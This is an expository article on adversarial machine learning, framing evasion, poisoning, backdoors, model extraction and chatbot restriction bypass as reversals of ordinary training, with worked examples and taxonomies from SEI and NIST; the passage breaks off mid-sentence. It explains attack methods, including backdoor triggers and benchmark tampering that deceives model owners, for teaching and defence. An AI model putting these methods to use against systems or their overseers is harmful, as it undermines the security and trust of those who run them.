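# Adversarial machine learning as a reversal of ordinary training

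## Training a model and attacking a model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defenses against them. A spammer who rewords a message until it gets through a filter is attacking such a system, and so is someone who plants false examples in a model's training data. Researchers often sort attacks by whether the adversary makes a system learn, do or reveal the wrong thing. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to work on spam filters in 2004, which showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past simple classifiers while keeping the message readable. The field drew wider attention a decade later, when researchers found the same weakness in image-recognition networks.

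Much of adversarial machine learning reverses the process of training a model. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs are good. An attack on a finished model usually holds those numbers fixed and adjusts the input until the output is wrong, or wrong in a way that benefits the attacker. Both use the same calculus. Attacks on training data fit this pattern less well because they change the model.

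### Model, loss and gradient

A model here is a function f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers representing, for example, an image, a text or a board position. The parameters θ, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. A classifier outputs a probability for each possible class.

The loss L compares that output with the correct answer y and gives a single number, which is high when the output is bad. Training lowers this number. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the procedure still used to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the actual and the desired output.

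The next step is to work out which weights to change and in which direction. One could raise the first weight by a tiny amount, run the model again, record how much the loss changed per unit of change in the weight, then restore the weight and repeat the process for each of the others. The resulting list of rates, one for each weight, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, written ∂L/∂θ. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so a step the opposite way lowers the loss, provided the step is small, because the rates hold only near the current point. *Gradient Attacks*, a tutorial from AI Village, a community of security researchers, compares the loss to a height map, with low ground where the model is right and high ground where it is wrong.

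Nothing ties this procedure to weights. One can nudge the first pixel of an image instead, then the second, and the list that comes out is ∂L/∂x, the gradient with respect to the input. So there are two possible updates, with η standing for the size of the step:

- Training: θ′ = θ − η · ∂L/∂θ, with x and y fixed.
- Attack: x′ = x + η · ∂L/∂x, with θ and y fixed.

The attack written here is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer will do.

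Back-propagation computes the whole gradient without nudging each number separately. It takes one forward run of the model and one backward pass, which starts at the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer. Suppose a layer computes h = Wx, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The gradient for the weights W is then δxᵀ, or error times input, and the gradient for the input x is Wᵀδ, or error times weights. Both use the same δ, so one backward pass can supply the gradients needed for either training or an attack. Training uses Wᵀδ at every layer except the first, which has no earlier weights to adjust. At that layer, Wᵀδ is ∂L/∂x, the gradient for the model's own input. Grosse and Ba, in *Optimizing the Input*, a 2019 university lecture, remind their students that they could have computed ∂L/∂x all along but never used it.

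### A worked example

A logistic classifier with two inputs is the smallest model that shows all this. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and converts z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that the label is 1. Let the weights be w = (2, −1), with no bias term, and let the input be x = (1, 1) with true label y = 1. Then z = 2 − 1 = 1 and p = 0.731, so the classifier predicts the correct label with moderate confidence, and its loss is −log p = 0.313.

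For this model, the derivative of the loss with respect to z is the error p − y, here −0.269. Since z is the product of w and x, the gradient for w is the error times x, and the gradient for x is the error times w. A small change in the first weight confirms this, since raising it from 2 to 2.01 lowers the loss from 0.3133 to 0.3106, a rate of about −0.27. One step of size 1 in each direction gives the following.

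| | Training step | Attack step |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | x = (1, 1) | w = (2, −1) |
| Gradient | (−0.269, −0.269) | (−0.538, 0.269) |
| Result of the step | w = (2.269, −0.731) | x = (0.462, 1.269) |
| New score z | 1.538 | −0.345 |
| New probability p | 0.823 | 0.415 |
| New loss | 0.195 | 0.880 |

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the attack has flipped the predicted class. It moved the score by 1.345, compared with 0.538 for training. The ratio of these changes, 5 to 2, equals the squared length of w divided by the squared length of x, so each attack step moves the score further when the model has large weights.

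The example assumes that the true label is still 1 at (0.462, 1.269). The arithmetic doesn't show this, and the point is a fair way from (1, 1). If the true label has also changed, the classifier has made no mistake and the attack has failed. Any real attack needs some reason to think that the correct label stays the same when the input is changed.

The change an attack makes to a photograph is usually too slight to see. Fleuret, in *Optimizing inputs*, a handout for a deep-learning course, runs the attack update on AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Within fifteen steps, AlexNet's label for a photograph of a Weimaraner, a hunting dog, goes from the right breed to Labrador retriever, then to brush kangaroo, then to sundial. Its label for a photograph of a desktop computer changes to desk only at the last step. Measured as vectors, the changes are 1.02% and 0.27% of the size of the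 original images, and a person would struggle to tell the altered images from the originals. Fleuret also tried 1,000 random changes instead of following the gradient, each twice as large as the successful change, and none altered the label. So the network is robust to random noise, and the attack works because it searches for a change that alters the label.

A single raw gradient step has much less effect on a real network than on the toy model. AI Village found that this plain update mostly failed on a small image classifier. The input gradients had lengths between 0.000002 and 0.003, while two images were typically 18 to 40 units apart. One possible reason, based on the logistic formula, is that p − y is close to zero when a model is confidently right, and this factor multiplies the rest of the gradient. An attacker can easily fix this by repeating the step, scaling the gradient to a fixed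 length, or keeping only the sign of each entry, as the fast gradient sign method does.

### How the attacker's problem differs from the trainer's

Although the two updates are symmetric, the people using them want different things. A trainer minimizes the average loss over many examples and hopes that the average will carry over to new ones. This assumes that training data and later inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains how an attacker violates both parts of this assumption. The attacker's inputs come from regions that the training data never covered, and they are not independent, because an attacker who has found one mistake can send it every time. If a classifier errs on one image in a thousand, ordinary users see an error rate of 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that image and keeps sending it sees a rate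 of 100%. A good test score is therefore weak evidence of security, even when it is measured correctly.

Training and attacking also differ in who moves first. The trainer fixes θ and puts the model into use, and the attacker then responds to that particular θ. Goodfellow considers this the main reason the problem remained unsolved. When the attacker moves first, the defender usually wins. For example, websites once used text CAPTCHAs, which show distorted letters, to keep out bots. Here the website's designer is the one trying to fool the neural network, and has to go first. The network's owner then collects the distorted letters and trains on them, and by 2013 such systems could read them.

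A defender testing a model can easily forget that the attacker acts after the defense is built. Biggio and Roli describe how Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files in 2013 and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files, and they attributed this robustness to the detector's nonlinear form, which seemed too hard to invert. But the strategy was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues realized that an attacker didn't need to invert the nonlinear function, because its gradient already shows which features to change. Their gradient attack succeeded against nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. The 2013 evasion rate had been low because the attack was weak. Researchers now call an attack adaptive when it is designed to target a specific, known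 defense. Tests that use only non-adaptive attacks give little evidence that a defense is robust.

The attacker has constraints too, though of another sort. A trainer may set θ to anything at all but has to find values that work on data not yet seen. An attacker needs no such generalization, since one x′ that works on one model is enough. What limits the attacker is the feasible set, the inputs that this attacker can produce or may produce. Writing S(x) for the feasible changes to a starting input x, the attack becomes a constrained problem:

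maximize L(f(x′; θ), y) over all x′ in S(x).

For images, S(x) commonly contains every picture within some distance of the original whose pixel values stay between 0 and 255. For malware, distance hardly matters, but the program has to keep working. An attacker can add code that never runs but cannot safely delete the code that does the damage, so for some detectors Biggio and Roli let the attacker only increase the relevant features.

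The distance rule for images is somewhat suspect, because real attackers have no reason to follow it. Goodfellow, who helped make it standard, calls the resulting contest a toy game. The rule is meant to settle the labelling question from the worked example without a human check, by assuming that an x′ close enough to a photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. Goodfellow prefers to define an adversarial example as any input that someone designed to make a model err, whether or not it involves a small change. This definition includes a photograph Goodfellow took of an apple in a mesh bag, because he chose the subject thinking the bag might confuse a classifier.

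The attacker and the trainer do not always want exactly opposite things. Someone who hopes to enter a building by fooling a face-recognition system needs it to identify them as a particular person with access, so being mistaken for a random stranger doesn't help. In a targeted attack like this, the attacker picks the desired wrong answer t, computes the loss against t instead of the correct answer y, and moves the input x *down* the gradient. An untargeted attack moves x up the gradient, so the direction differs between the two kinds of attack, but both change the input and leave the weights alone.

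### Threat models and access

Whether a model is secure depends on who is attacking it, so a claim about security needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and Roli divide each part further. An attacker's goal may be to get one bad item past a detector, to make the system useless for everyone, or to extract private information. Knowledge covers the training data, the model's features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Capability covers whether the attacker can change the training data or only the inputs to the finished model, and which changes the feasible set allows.

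Most papers state the attacker's level of knowledge in their titles. With white-box access, the attacker knows the parameters and can compute ∂L/∂x directly, as in the worked example. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's answers to queries, where a query is one input and its answer. Gray-box access covers the wide range of cases in between. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently and says they should specify whether the attacker knows the task, the type of algorithm and its details; whether the attacker can send test inputs; and whether the answers include probabilities or just the winning class.

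An attacker who cannot see a model's parameters can often still fool it. A common tactic is to train a substitute model, either on similar data or on the target model's answers, compute gradients on the substitute, and send the resulting inputs to the target. This works because inputs that fool one model often fool another. In one experiment Goodfellow reports, images that fooled every network in a set of substitutes also fooled the target almost every time. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking a classifier of animal pictures, for example, knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training data contained animals.

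White-box testing is useful even when no real attacker would have access to the model's parameters. It comes closest to the worst case, and a defender whose model withstands it does not have to rely on the parameters staying secret.

### Early searches over inputs

In 1986, the year he co-wrote the paper that popularized back-propagation for training, Ronald Williams also worked out how to use it to find a network's input. He did not have an adversary in mind. Williams (1986), *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, starts by observing that a network involves an input, a set of weights and an output, and that one can solve for any of them given the other two. An ordinary forward run computes the output from the input and weights, and learning finds the weights from the input and output. To find the input from the weights and output, one back-propagates the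 error as in learning but takes the gradient over the inputs instead of the weights.

Williams tried this on a very small network similar to NETtalk, which turned spelling into speech sounds. The small network took three letters at a time and gave the sound of the middle one. Williams trained it on seven words (can, car, con, wan, war, was, won), froze the weights and ran it backwards to make it spell. All letter units started at about 0.1. Williams set a speech sound as the target output and adjusted the letter units, typically for 50 rounds, until the network produced that sound, then shifted the letters one place along and set the next sound. For "was", the best guess for the vowel was an o after two sounds, and changed to an a after the final /z/. In every sequence, the correct vowel had clearly the highest value once Williams had set the sound that distinguished it from the alternatives.

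Near the end of the paper, Williams calls inversion and learning "dual instances of the same general mathematical problem" and notes that both generally have too many solutions. In the toy classifier above, for example, every input with 2x₁ − x₂ = 1 gives p = 0.731, so (1, 1), (2, 3), (0, −1) and infinitely many others all fit. Williams names two remedies. One is to require a single solution that satisfies many cases at once, and the other is to take the solution nearest to a given starting point. Training relies heavily on the first, since one θ has to work for a whole dataset, while attackers on image classifiers later adopted the second.

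Alexander Linden and Jörg Kindermann, at a West German research center, independently rediscovered the method. In *Inversion of multilayer nets* (1989), they start from some input and adjust it step by step to minimize the squared error against a target output. They report that the result depends on the starting point, and they recommend the method for testing how reliable a network is. They gave a fuller treatment in *Inversion of neural networks by gradient descent* (1990). According to Suhail and Sethi's *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (2024), the 1990 paper showed that digit-recognition networks classified unfamiliar digits well but often failed to reject random patterns. This was an early example of a problem that became well known more than twenty years later, in which networks perform well on real data but confidently give meaningless answers for other inputs.

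The early researchers had already thought of a way to repair the network. In the newsgroup post *Re: Network Inversion*, Linden (1992) recalls that inversion easily produces counterexamples very close to the boundary between two classes. A person can label these correctly and add them to the training set, which moves the boundary. Min-max training automates something similar by building an attacker into the training loop. Most of the work on Linden's list, though, was about control. If a network predicts the result of an action, one can keep the network fixed and search for the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Linden and colleagues used this method to balance a pole on a moving cart.

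By the end of the 1990s, the formulation had come close to that of a modern attack. In *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999) objected that gradient descent from a random start finds random inversions, over which the user has little control, and proposed constrained optimization instead. In one version, the user chooses a reference point and an output, and the method searches for the nearest input to that point that produces the output, with every input value inside a permitted range. If the reference point is a photograph and the chosen output is a wrong label, the result is a targeted adversarial example. Lu and colleagues intended the method for checking and improving how well networks generalize.

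Researchers still study inversion. Like Williams, *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) contrasts training, the search for θ given the data, with inversion, the search for x given θ. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) inverts the network one layer at a time, starting from the output, without gradient descent. Because many inputs can produce the same output, it uses the null space of each weight matrix, the set of directions in which the layer's input can change without changing the matrix's output.

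### Feature visualization

The best-known use of the search outside attacks is feature visualization, which produces images showing what part of a network responds to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare it with how neuroscientists look for the stimulus that makes a brain cell fire most. The researcher picks a unit inside a trained image network, starts from random noise, and adjusts the pixels along the gradient to increase that unit's activation, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

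The pictures can correct a wrong guess about what a unit detects. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a unit whose optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Photographs that strongly activated the unit fitted that reading, including one of a spoon with a fur-like color and texture. Fleuret finds that images optimized for the class "king crab" contain rectangular shapes as well as legs, probably because people photograph king crabs on plates in restaurants, with tables and chairs nearby.

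Without further constraints, however, the search returns fine-grained noise that the unit responds to very strongly, rather than a recognizable picture. Fleuret explains this with human heights. Hardly any men are three meters tall, but a three-meter human would be even more likely to be a man than a two-meter one. Similarly, a classifier estimates how probable a class is given an image, and its training doesn't require it to account for whether the image could ever occur. Maximizing its output therefore leads away from ordinary examples. To get recognizable pictures, researchers subtract a penalty h(x) for unrealistic images and maximize f(x; θ) − h(x). *Feature Visualization* arranges the methods by how strong this penalty is, from looking only through real photographs to imposing no penalty at all, where "we end up with adversarial examples."

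Engineers face a similar difficulty when they use this search for design. *Deep Learning for Explicitly Modeling Optimization Landscapes* (2017) trains a network to predict how well a candidate solution will score, then freezes the weights and adjusts the candidate until the predicted score approaches the maximum. If the network models the problem poorly, the search may produce an unintended adversarial example, a candidate with a high predicted score but a low actual one.

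In the research that made adversarial examples famous, two groups arrived at gradient attacks on neural networks at about the same time. Biggio and Roli, who belonged to one of them, write that the groups started with different aims. Their own group wanted to evade spam and malware detectors. The other, led by Christian Szegedy, was trying to visualize what image networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. Szegedy and colleagues expected the background to shift or the object to change shape, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

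## The learn, do and reveal classification as three optimization problems

The searches described so far were all for an input to a finished model. Attackers can also interfere with a model while it is learning, or query a finished one to find out what it contains. The learn, do and reveal classification covers all three kinds of attack, each of which is a search for a different unknown.

### Where the classification comes from

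The Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2023), a research center at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense, teaches the classification in an introductory lesson. An adversary who can manipulate the data, the model or both can corrupt what a system learns, what it does or what it reveals. The lesson gives an example of each. Planted training images teach a network to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a certain trigger appears. A faint noise pattern added to a photo makes a trained network label a panda as a gibbon. A customer duplicates a company's model using only its answers to queries.

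The lesson cites *Robust and Secure AI*, a 2021 SEI white paper, as its source for the scheme. *The Beginnings of AI Engineering*, a November 2021 talk by the director of the SEI's AI division, devotes a slide to the three classes (Gaston, 2021). An episode of SEI Webcasts calls the attacker's side of the subject "counter AI".

The grouping is older than the SEI's wording. Kegelmeyer (2018), in *A Brief Survey of Adversarial Concerns in Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, lists three goals for an adversary: subvert the model by adjusting its training data, evade it by adjusting the test data, or make it reveal more than its owners intended. The SEI's classes are nearly the same, but its "learn" includes direct changes to a model's parameters as well as the training data changes that Kegelmeyer calls "subvert". This difference matters when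 the classes are written as equations.

Both versions are coarser than the three-dimensional scheme that Marco Barreno and colleagues proposed in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the dimensions as later researchers used them. The first is influence: a causative attack undermines learning, and an exploratory attack targets the finished classifier. The second is the kind of violation, which can be of integrity, availability or privacy. These match the three goals that Biggio and Roli give attackers: getting a bad item accepted, making the system useless, and extracting private information, such as a client's stored biometric template. The third is specificity, meaning whether the attacker targets particular inputs or any input. *Security Matters* (2018) describes influence as how much control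 the attacker has over training, so it is a matter of degree.

Crossing influence with violation gives six combinations. "Learn" covers every causative attack, regardless of the attacker's goal. "Do" and "reveal" divide the exploratory attacks by what the attacker gets. So the three names don't classify attacks by a single criterion, and some attacks belong under two of them. For example, someone might plant training data that makes a model memorize private records, then query the model to extract them. Kegelmeyer allows for this when he writes that attackers can recover training data from models they have "subverted or probed".

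### The three problems

Goodfellow presents machine learning as a pipeline. A training algorithm A takes in training data D and produces parameters θ = A(D). The model then uses θ to turn a new input x into an output, written f(x; θ) as before. An attacker can change D, change x, or study the output.

A *do* attack is the constrained problem from the previous section, with the attacker's own objective U in place of the loss:

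choose x′ in S(x) to maximize U(f(x′; θ)), with θ fixed.

For an untargeted attack, U is the loss against the correct answer y, and for a targeted attack, it is the negative loss against the chosen answer t. U can also be something that never appeared in the model's training, such as whether a language model hands over a file.

A *reveal* attack has two steps. The attacker first chooses queries q₁, …, qₙ and collects the answers aᵢ = f(qᵢ; θ). The second step is to look for parameters that would explain those answers:

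choose θ̂ to minimize Σ L(f(qᵢ; θ̂), aᵢ), with the queries and answers fixed.

This is the ordinary training problem, with the target's answers used as the correct labels. The attacker trains a second model as a copy of the target, whose own parameters don't change.

An attacker can recover the logistic classifier from the earlier worked example, which has weights (2, −1) and no bias term, with two queries. Suppose the attacker knows the form of the model but not the weights, and the model returns its probability p. Taking log(p/(1 − p)) undoes the last step of the model and gives the score z. The query (1, 0) returns p = 0.881, so z = 2, which is the first weight. The query (0, 1) returns p = 0.269, so z = −1, which is the second. Large networks are much harder to recover because they have far more unknown weights, and the equations relating those weights to the outputs aren't linear.

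If the attacker wants the training data instead, the unknown is a dataset D̂ such that a model trained on it would answer as the target does: f(qᵢ; A(D̂)) ≈ aᵢ. Many datasets could fit, so the attacker usually needs other knowledge of what the data look like. The SEI lesson describes a shortcut that avoids A. The attacker starts from random noise and adjusts it until the model confidently recognizes a person, by which point the noise has begun to look like a face. This is a search over x with θ fixed, the same computation as a do attack, and it counts as a reveal attack only because the attacker wants the result to reveal something about the training data.

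In a *learn* attack the attacker works one stage earlier:

choose D′ in S(D) to maximize U(A(D′)), with A fixed.

Here S(D) is the set of datasets the attacker could produce, for example the original data with 1% of the examples replaced, and U scores a whole model instead of a single answer. Since A is a search for parameters with low loss, the attacker faces one optimization inside another. Testing a candidate D′ takes, in principle, a complete training run, while testing a candidate x′ takes only one run of the model.

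| | What is fixed | What is searched | What is gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Training data D | Parameters θ | A model that works on new data |
| Do | The target's parameters θ | An input x′ | An output the attacker wants |
| Reveal | The target's parameters θ, usually unknown to the attacker | Queries, then the θ̂ or D̂ that explains the answers | A copy of the model, or private data |
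| Learn | The training algorithm A | Training data D′ | A model that serves the attacker |

The model is fixed in do attacks and reveal attacks, but not in learn attacks, whose purpose is to change it.

Treating A as a function from datasets to models restores some of the symmetry, since do and learn attackers are then both searching for an input to a function they can't change. But A is less convenient to attack than f. Training usually involves randomness in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same D′ can produce different models. The trainer may also clean the data or switch algorithms, in which case the attacker has optimized D′ for the wrong function.

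### Two kinds of learning

The word "learn" causes confusion because attackers learn too. The *Artificial Intelligence* page of the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines adversarial machine learning as extracting information about a system, or "learning how to manipulate the inputs", to get a preferred outcome. Here, the attacker does the learning. This definition covers reveal and do attacks well, but it includes poisoning only if training data count as inputs.

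In a learn attack, the model being trained is the victim's. An attacker who trains a substitute model to prepare an attack on someone else's classifier isn't carrying out a learn attack, because this training leaves the classifier's parameters unchanged.

### Machine teaching

The learn problem also arises without an attacker. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) treats poisoning as a special case of teaching. Machine teaching reverses ordinary learning, which goes from a dataset D to a model. A teacher starts with a target model θ* and looks for a dataset that will lead the student to it. By the paper's test, "whenever one is optimizing data it is machine teaching", while optimizing a model is machine learning.

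The teacher already has the model θ*, but usually has to teach it through training data because they can't put θ* into the student directly. For example, a geologist who knows how to tell igneous rocks from sedimentary ones has to choose samples to show the class. A poisoner similarly has a malicious θ* in mind but no access to the victim's parameters.

A teacher can teach with far fewer examples than random sampling requires. Suppose a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers at or above the threshold get one label and numbers below it get the other. It needs about a thousand random examples to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If it can choose which numbers to have labeled, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about ten. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples for any precision, one just below the threshold and one just above.

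This comparison flatters the poisoner somewhat. The teacher in the example supplies the entire training set, whereas a poisoner typically controls a small part of one and has to outweigh the rest. Zhu and colleagues write the poisoner's version with the existing data included:

choose δ to minimize ‖A(D + δ) − θ*‖ + c‖δ‖.

The first term measures how far the trained model ends up from the one the attacker wants. The second penalizes large changes to the data because they are easier to detect, and the constant c sets the weight of this penalty.

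The teacher also has to know which algorithm the learner uses, because data that works for one algorithm can fail for another. Suppose a learner fits the line y = θx, and the teacher wants it to arrive at θ* = 2 from a single example at x = 1. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, the example (1, 2) works. If it uses ridge regression, which penalizes large values of θ, a penalty of weight 1 pulls the estimate halfway to zero, and the same example gives θ = 1. To get θ = 2, the teacher has to send (1, 4), even though that point is well off the desired line.

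Zhu and colleagues point out that if the teacher knows the student uses ridge regression but doesn't know the weight of the penalty, no finite dataset is guaranteed to teach θ* exactly. The teacher can still give the student a few examples, ask it for a prediction, and use the answer to estimate the penalty before choosing the next examples. In this attack, the teacher learns about the student while training it. A teacher that doesn't know which algorithm the student uses can still supply datasets, observe how badly each one turns out, and search for a better one without derivatives.

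They also compare teaching to sending a coded message, where θ* is the message, the dataset is the code, and A is the decoder. Generally many datasets decode to the same model, and the teacher picks the one that requires the least effort. Williams also found many solutions when he inverted neural networks, and one of his remedies was to take the solution nearest a starting point. A poisoner who keeps δ small applies that remedy to a dataset.

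### Steering a learner over time

So far the attacker has supplied all the data at once. Many systems keep learning while in use, so the order and timing of the examples matter. Zhu and colleagues describe a spam filter that constantly adjusts its threshold as legitimate mail changes. An attacker who knows the algorithm can send messages designed to shift the threshold until certain spam gets through.

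This is a control problem, of the kind engineers solve when they steer a rocket. The system has a state that changes over time, and the controller chooses an action at each step. For a model that learns by gradient descent, the state is the current parameters θₜ, the action is the next training example dₜ, and the rule for getting from one state to the next is the ordinary training update:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∂L(dₜ; θₜ)/∂θ.

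An attacker who knows the starting parameters, the loss and the step size η can calculate in advance the parameters θ that any sequence of examples will produce. The attacker then picks a sequence that brings θ close enough to the desired value while minimizing, for example, the number of messages sent or the chance of getting caught. An attacker who can also watch the filter's decisions along the way can adjust later examples in response.

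Unlike the machine-teaching account, the control view also covers do and reveal attacks. If η is zero, the model has stopped learning and the attacker's actions do not change the state. The attacker can only choose an input that immediately produces the desired output, which is a do attack. A reveal attack on a model corresponds to system identification in control engineering, which means working out the rules of an unknown system from its inputs and outputs. Engineers often have to do this before they can control a system, and attackers often steal a copy of a model for the same reason. As Goodfellow notes, a stolen copy can help an attacker build better adversarial examples or recover private training data.

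The control picture doesn't make the calculation easier. In a network with billions of parameters, the state has billions of dimensions, and an outside attacker can rarely see it.

### How the classes fit NIST's taxonomy

The NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) is the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary. It sorts attacks first by the security property that the attacker breaks. An availability attack stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An integrity attack makes the system produce what the attacker wants, against its intended purpose. A privacy attack leaks restricted information about the training data or the model, so copying a model counts as one. For generative systems, such as chatbots, the report adds misuse, in which someone gets around developers' restrictions on harmful uses. A fifth heading,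 supply chain, covers corrupted components that a victim takes from a supplier.

These headings name what the victim loses or, for supply chain, how the attack reaches the victim. The learn, do and reveal classes depend largely on what the attacker searches for, so a heading can include attacks from more than one class.

| NIST heading | Learn | Do | Reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Training data that ruins accuracy generally | Inputs that waste time or energy | |
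| Integrity | Training data that causes chosen errors | Altered inputs that the model misclassifies | |
| Privacy | Training data that makes a model leak | Instructions that make a chatbot disclose data it can reach | Copying a model; testing whether a record was in the training data |
| Misuse | | Prompts that get around restrictions | |
| Supply chain | Poisoned data or models from a supplier | | |

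Misuse is the easiest attack to classify, because the model stays fixed and the attacker searches for a prompt that produces the forbidden output. Several other attacks don't fit the formal problems as well.

A backdoor attack requires searching for both training data D′ and a test input x′. The attacker plants training examples that contain a trigger, such as a small sticker, and later shows the finished model an input with the same trigger. The attacker has to choose D′ and x′ together because the trigger has to match, so a backdoor is a learn attack that takes effect through a do attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

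In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that take unusually long to process or use unusual amounts of power, and other users wait. This resembles a do attack because θ is fixed and the attacker searches over x′. The same formula applies if U measures the time or energy needed to compute f(x′; θ) instead of the answer. The name "do the wrong thing" fits loosely, since the model's answer may be perfectly correct.

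Direct tampering with weights is the worst fit. Vassilev and colleagues call it model poisoning and describe two common routes. One is federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, and a malicious participant can send a harmful update. The other is the supply chain, where a supplier can corrupt the model before the victim receives it. In its plainest form the problem is:

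choose θ′ to maximize U(f(·; θ′)).

An attacker who manipulates a model's parameters directly doesn't need to change any data or go through the training algorithm. The attacker adjusts the parameters to improve a score, as a trainer does, but the score serves a malicious goal. The search is therefore ordinary training rather than a reversal of it. The SEI lesson classifies parameter manipulation under "learn", which is a fair description of the damage, since the victim ends up with a model that has the wrong parameters.

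An attacker who controls the source code can even rewrite A itself, for instance by altering its random number generator or an open-source library it uses. The training algorithm can then no longer be treated as fixed. The three formal problems describe attackers who have to work through a system's inputs, but attackers who can edit the system have less need to search for clever inputs.

### An attack on what?

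A more basic difficulty is that none of these formulas can be used to tell whether anyone's security has suffered. April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos raised this in January 2020 in the Software Engineering Institute's *Comments on NIST IR 8269*. They were responding to *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), an early draft of NIST's terminology that NIST has since replaced. The draft took its terms from academic research on how algorithms fail. The three argued that security specialists ask whether a system is secure relative to a security policy, a statement of what needs protecting, rather than whether it is secure in general.

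Their example is a single model that counts the people in a video frame and can save a thumbnail of each one. At a door with a badge reader and a PIN pad, the model helps prevent unauthorized entry, and the thumbnails help with later audits. A pharmacy chain uses the same model to count customers waiting in line and plan staffing. The chain's policy protects customers' identities and requires the thumbnails to be off, so saving them in the store violates security even though it supports security at the door.

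Suppose the model tends to miss people in winter hats. At the door this is a security weakness, because an intruder in a hat could follow an employee inside. In the store it makes the counts less accurate, and perhaps makes it harder to compare shops in cold and warm regions, but it breaks no security rule. If someone designs a hat to fool this model, they have solved the do problem with the same θ and the same x′ in both places, but they have violated security only at the door.

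Goodfellow defines an adversarial example as an input that someone designed to make a model err, so the hat is one in either building. The SEI authors say that the wearer's intentions don't decide whether a violation has occurred. Both positions can be right, since Goodfellow's is about how an input came to exist and the SEI authors' is about what it does to a particular system. The problem is that much of the research literature calls every successful search an attack.

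The objection doesn't change the mathematics of the three problems, but it does mean that the standard for "wrong" in "do the wrong thing" has to come from outside the model. Vassilev and colleagues' definitions already depend on such a standard, because an integrity attack works against a system's *intended* objectives and a privacy attack leaks *restricted* information. Misuse depends on it most. A user who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to write malware may get an accurate, well-organized answer, and it is a violation because the developer had forbidden it.

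The SEI paper also describes an attack that none of the three classes covers. Owners of a deployed model often test it on benchmark data to see whether it still works. An adversary who tampers with the benchmark can make a working model appear to be failing, so its owners waste money retraining it, or make a failing model appear to work, so they keep trusting it. Both versions deceive the people running the model, which need not have learned, done or revealed anything wrong. The 2019 draft had a label for only the first version.

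Later in 2020, the three authors and their colleague Allen Householder wrote *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), which considers what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers, the public labels that security teams use to track known software flaws. The paper treats flaws in learning algorithms (A) separately from flaws in particular trained models (θ). It explains that in ordinary software, a flaw in a communications protocol passes to every program that implements the protocol, and a single identifier makes clear that the protocol's designers have to fix it. By the same reasoning, a weakness in a training algorithm would pass to the models it produces, and retraining a model with the same algorithm wouldn't remove it.

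Spring and colleagues define a vulnerability as a set of conditions that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The CVE program has no strict definition. Under its rules, an issue counts as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one, even if other companies whose products share the affected code disagree.

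## Image changes that make a classifier err

The best-known attack comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labeled a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the attack moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, GoogLeNet labeled the image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. People can't see the difference, because 0.007 on GoogLeNet's scale is about one of the 256 levels that image files usually use to store each value. The attack kept the network's weights fixed and searched over pixel values, limited only by how far each value could move.

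### Two searches from 2013

Two groups had already used gradients to find such inputs. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) studies classifiers that compute a score g(x), positive for malicious items and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker lowers the score while keeping the item within a set distance of the original. In each round, the attacker takes one step down the gradient of g and, if the step leaves the permitted region, moves the item back to the region's edge. The attacker keeps going after the score turns negative, because a small shift in the threshold could catch an item that barely passes.

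One test of this attack used a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. The altered 3 was reliably classified as a 7 but hardly looked like one. Adding a term that rewarded resemblance to real 7s made the search produce a shape between the two digits. In another test, the attacker could only add keywords to malicious PDF files, and adding five to ten nearly always got a file past a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much safer at first. But their score was almost flat far from the boundary, so the search had no slope to follow until the resemblance term provided one.

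Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked for the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label t. They approximated the answer by solving

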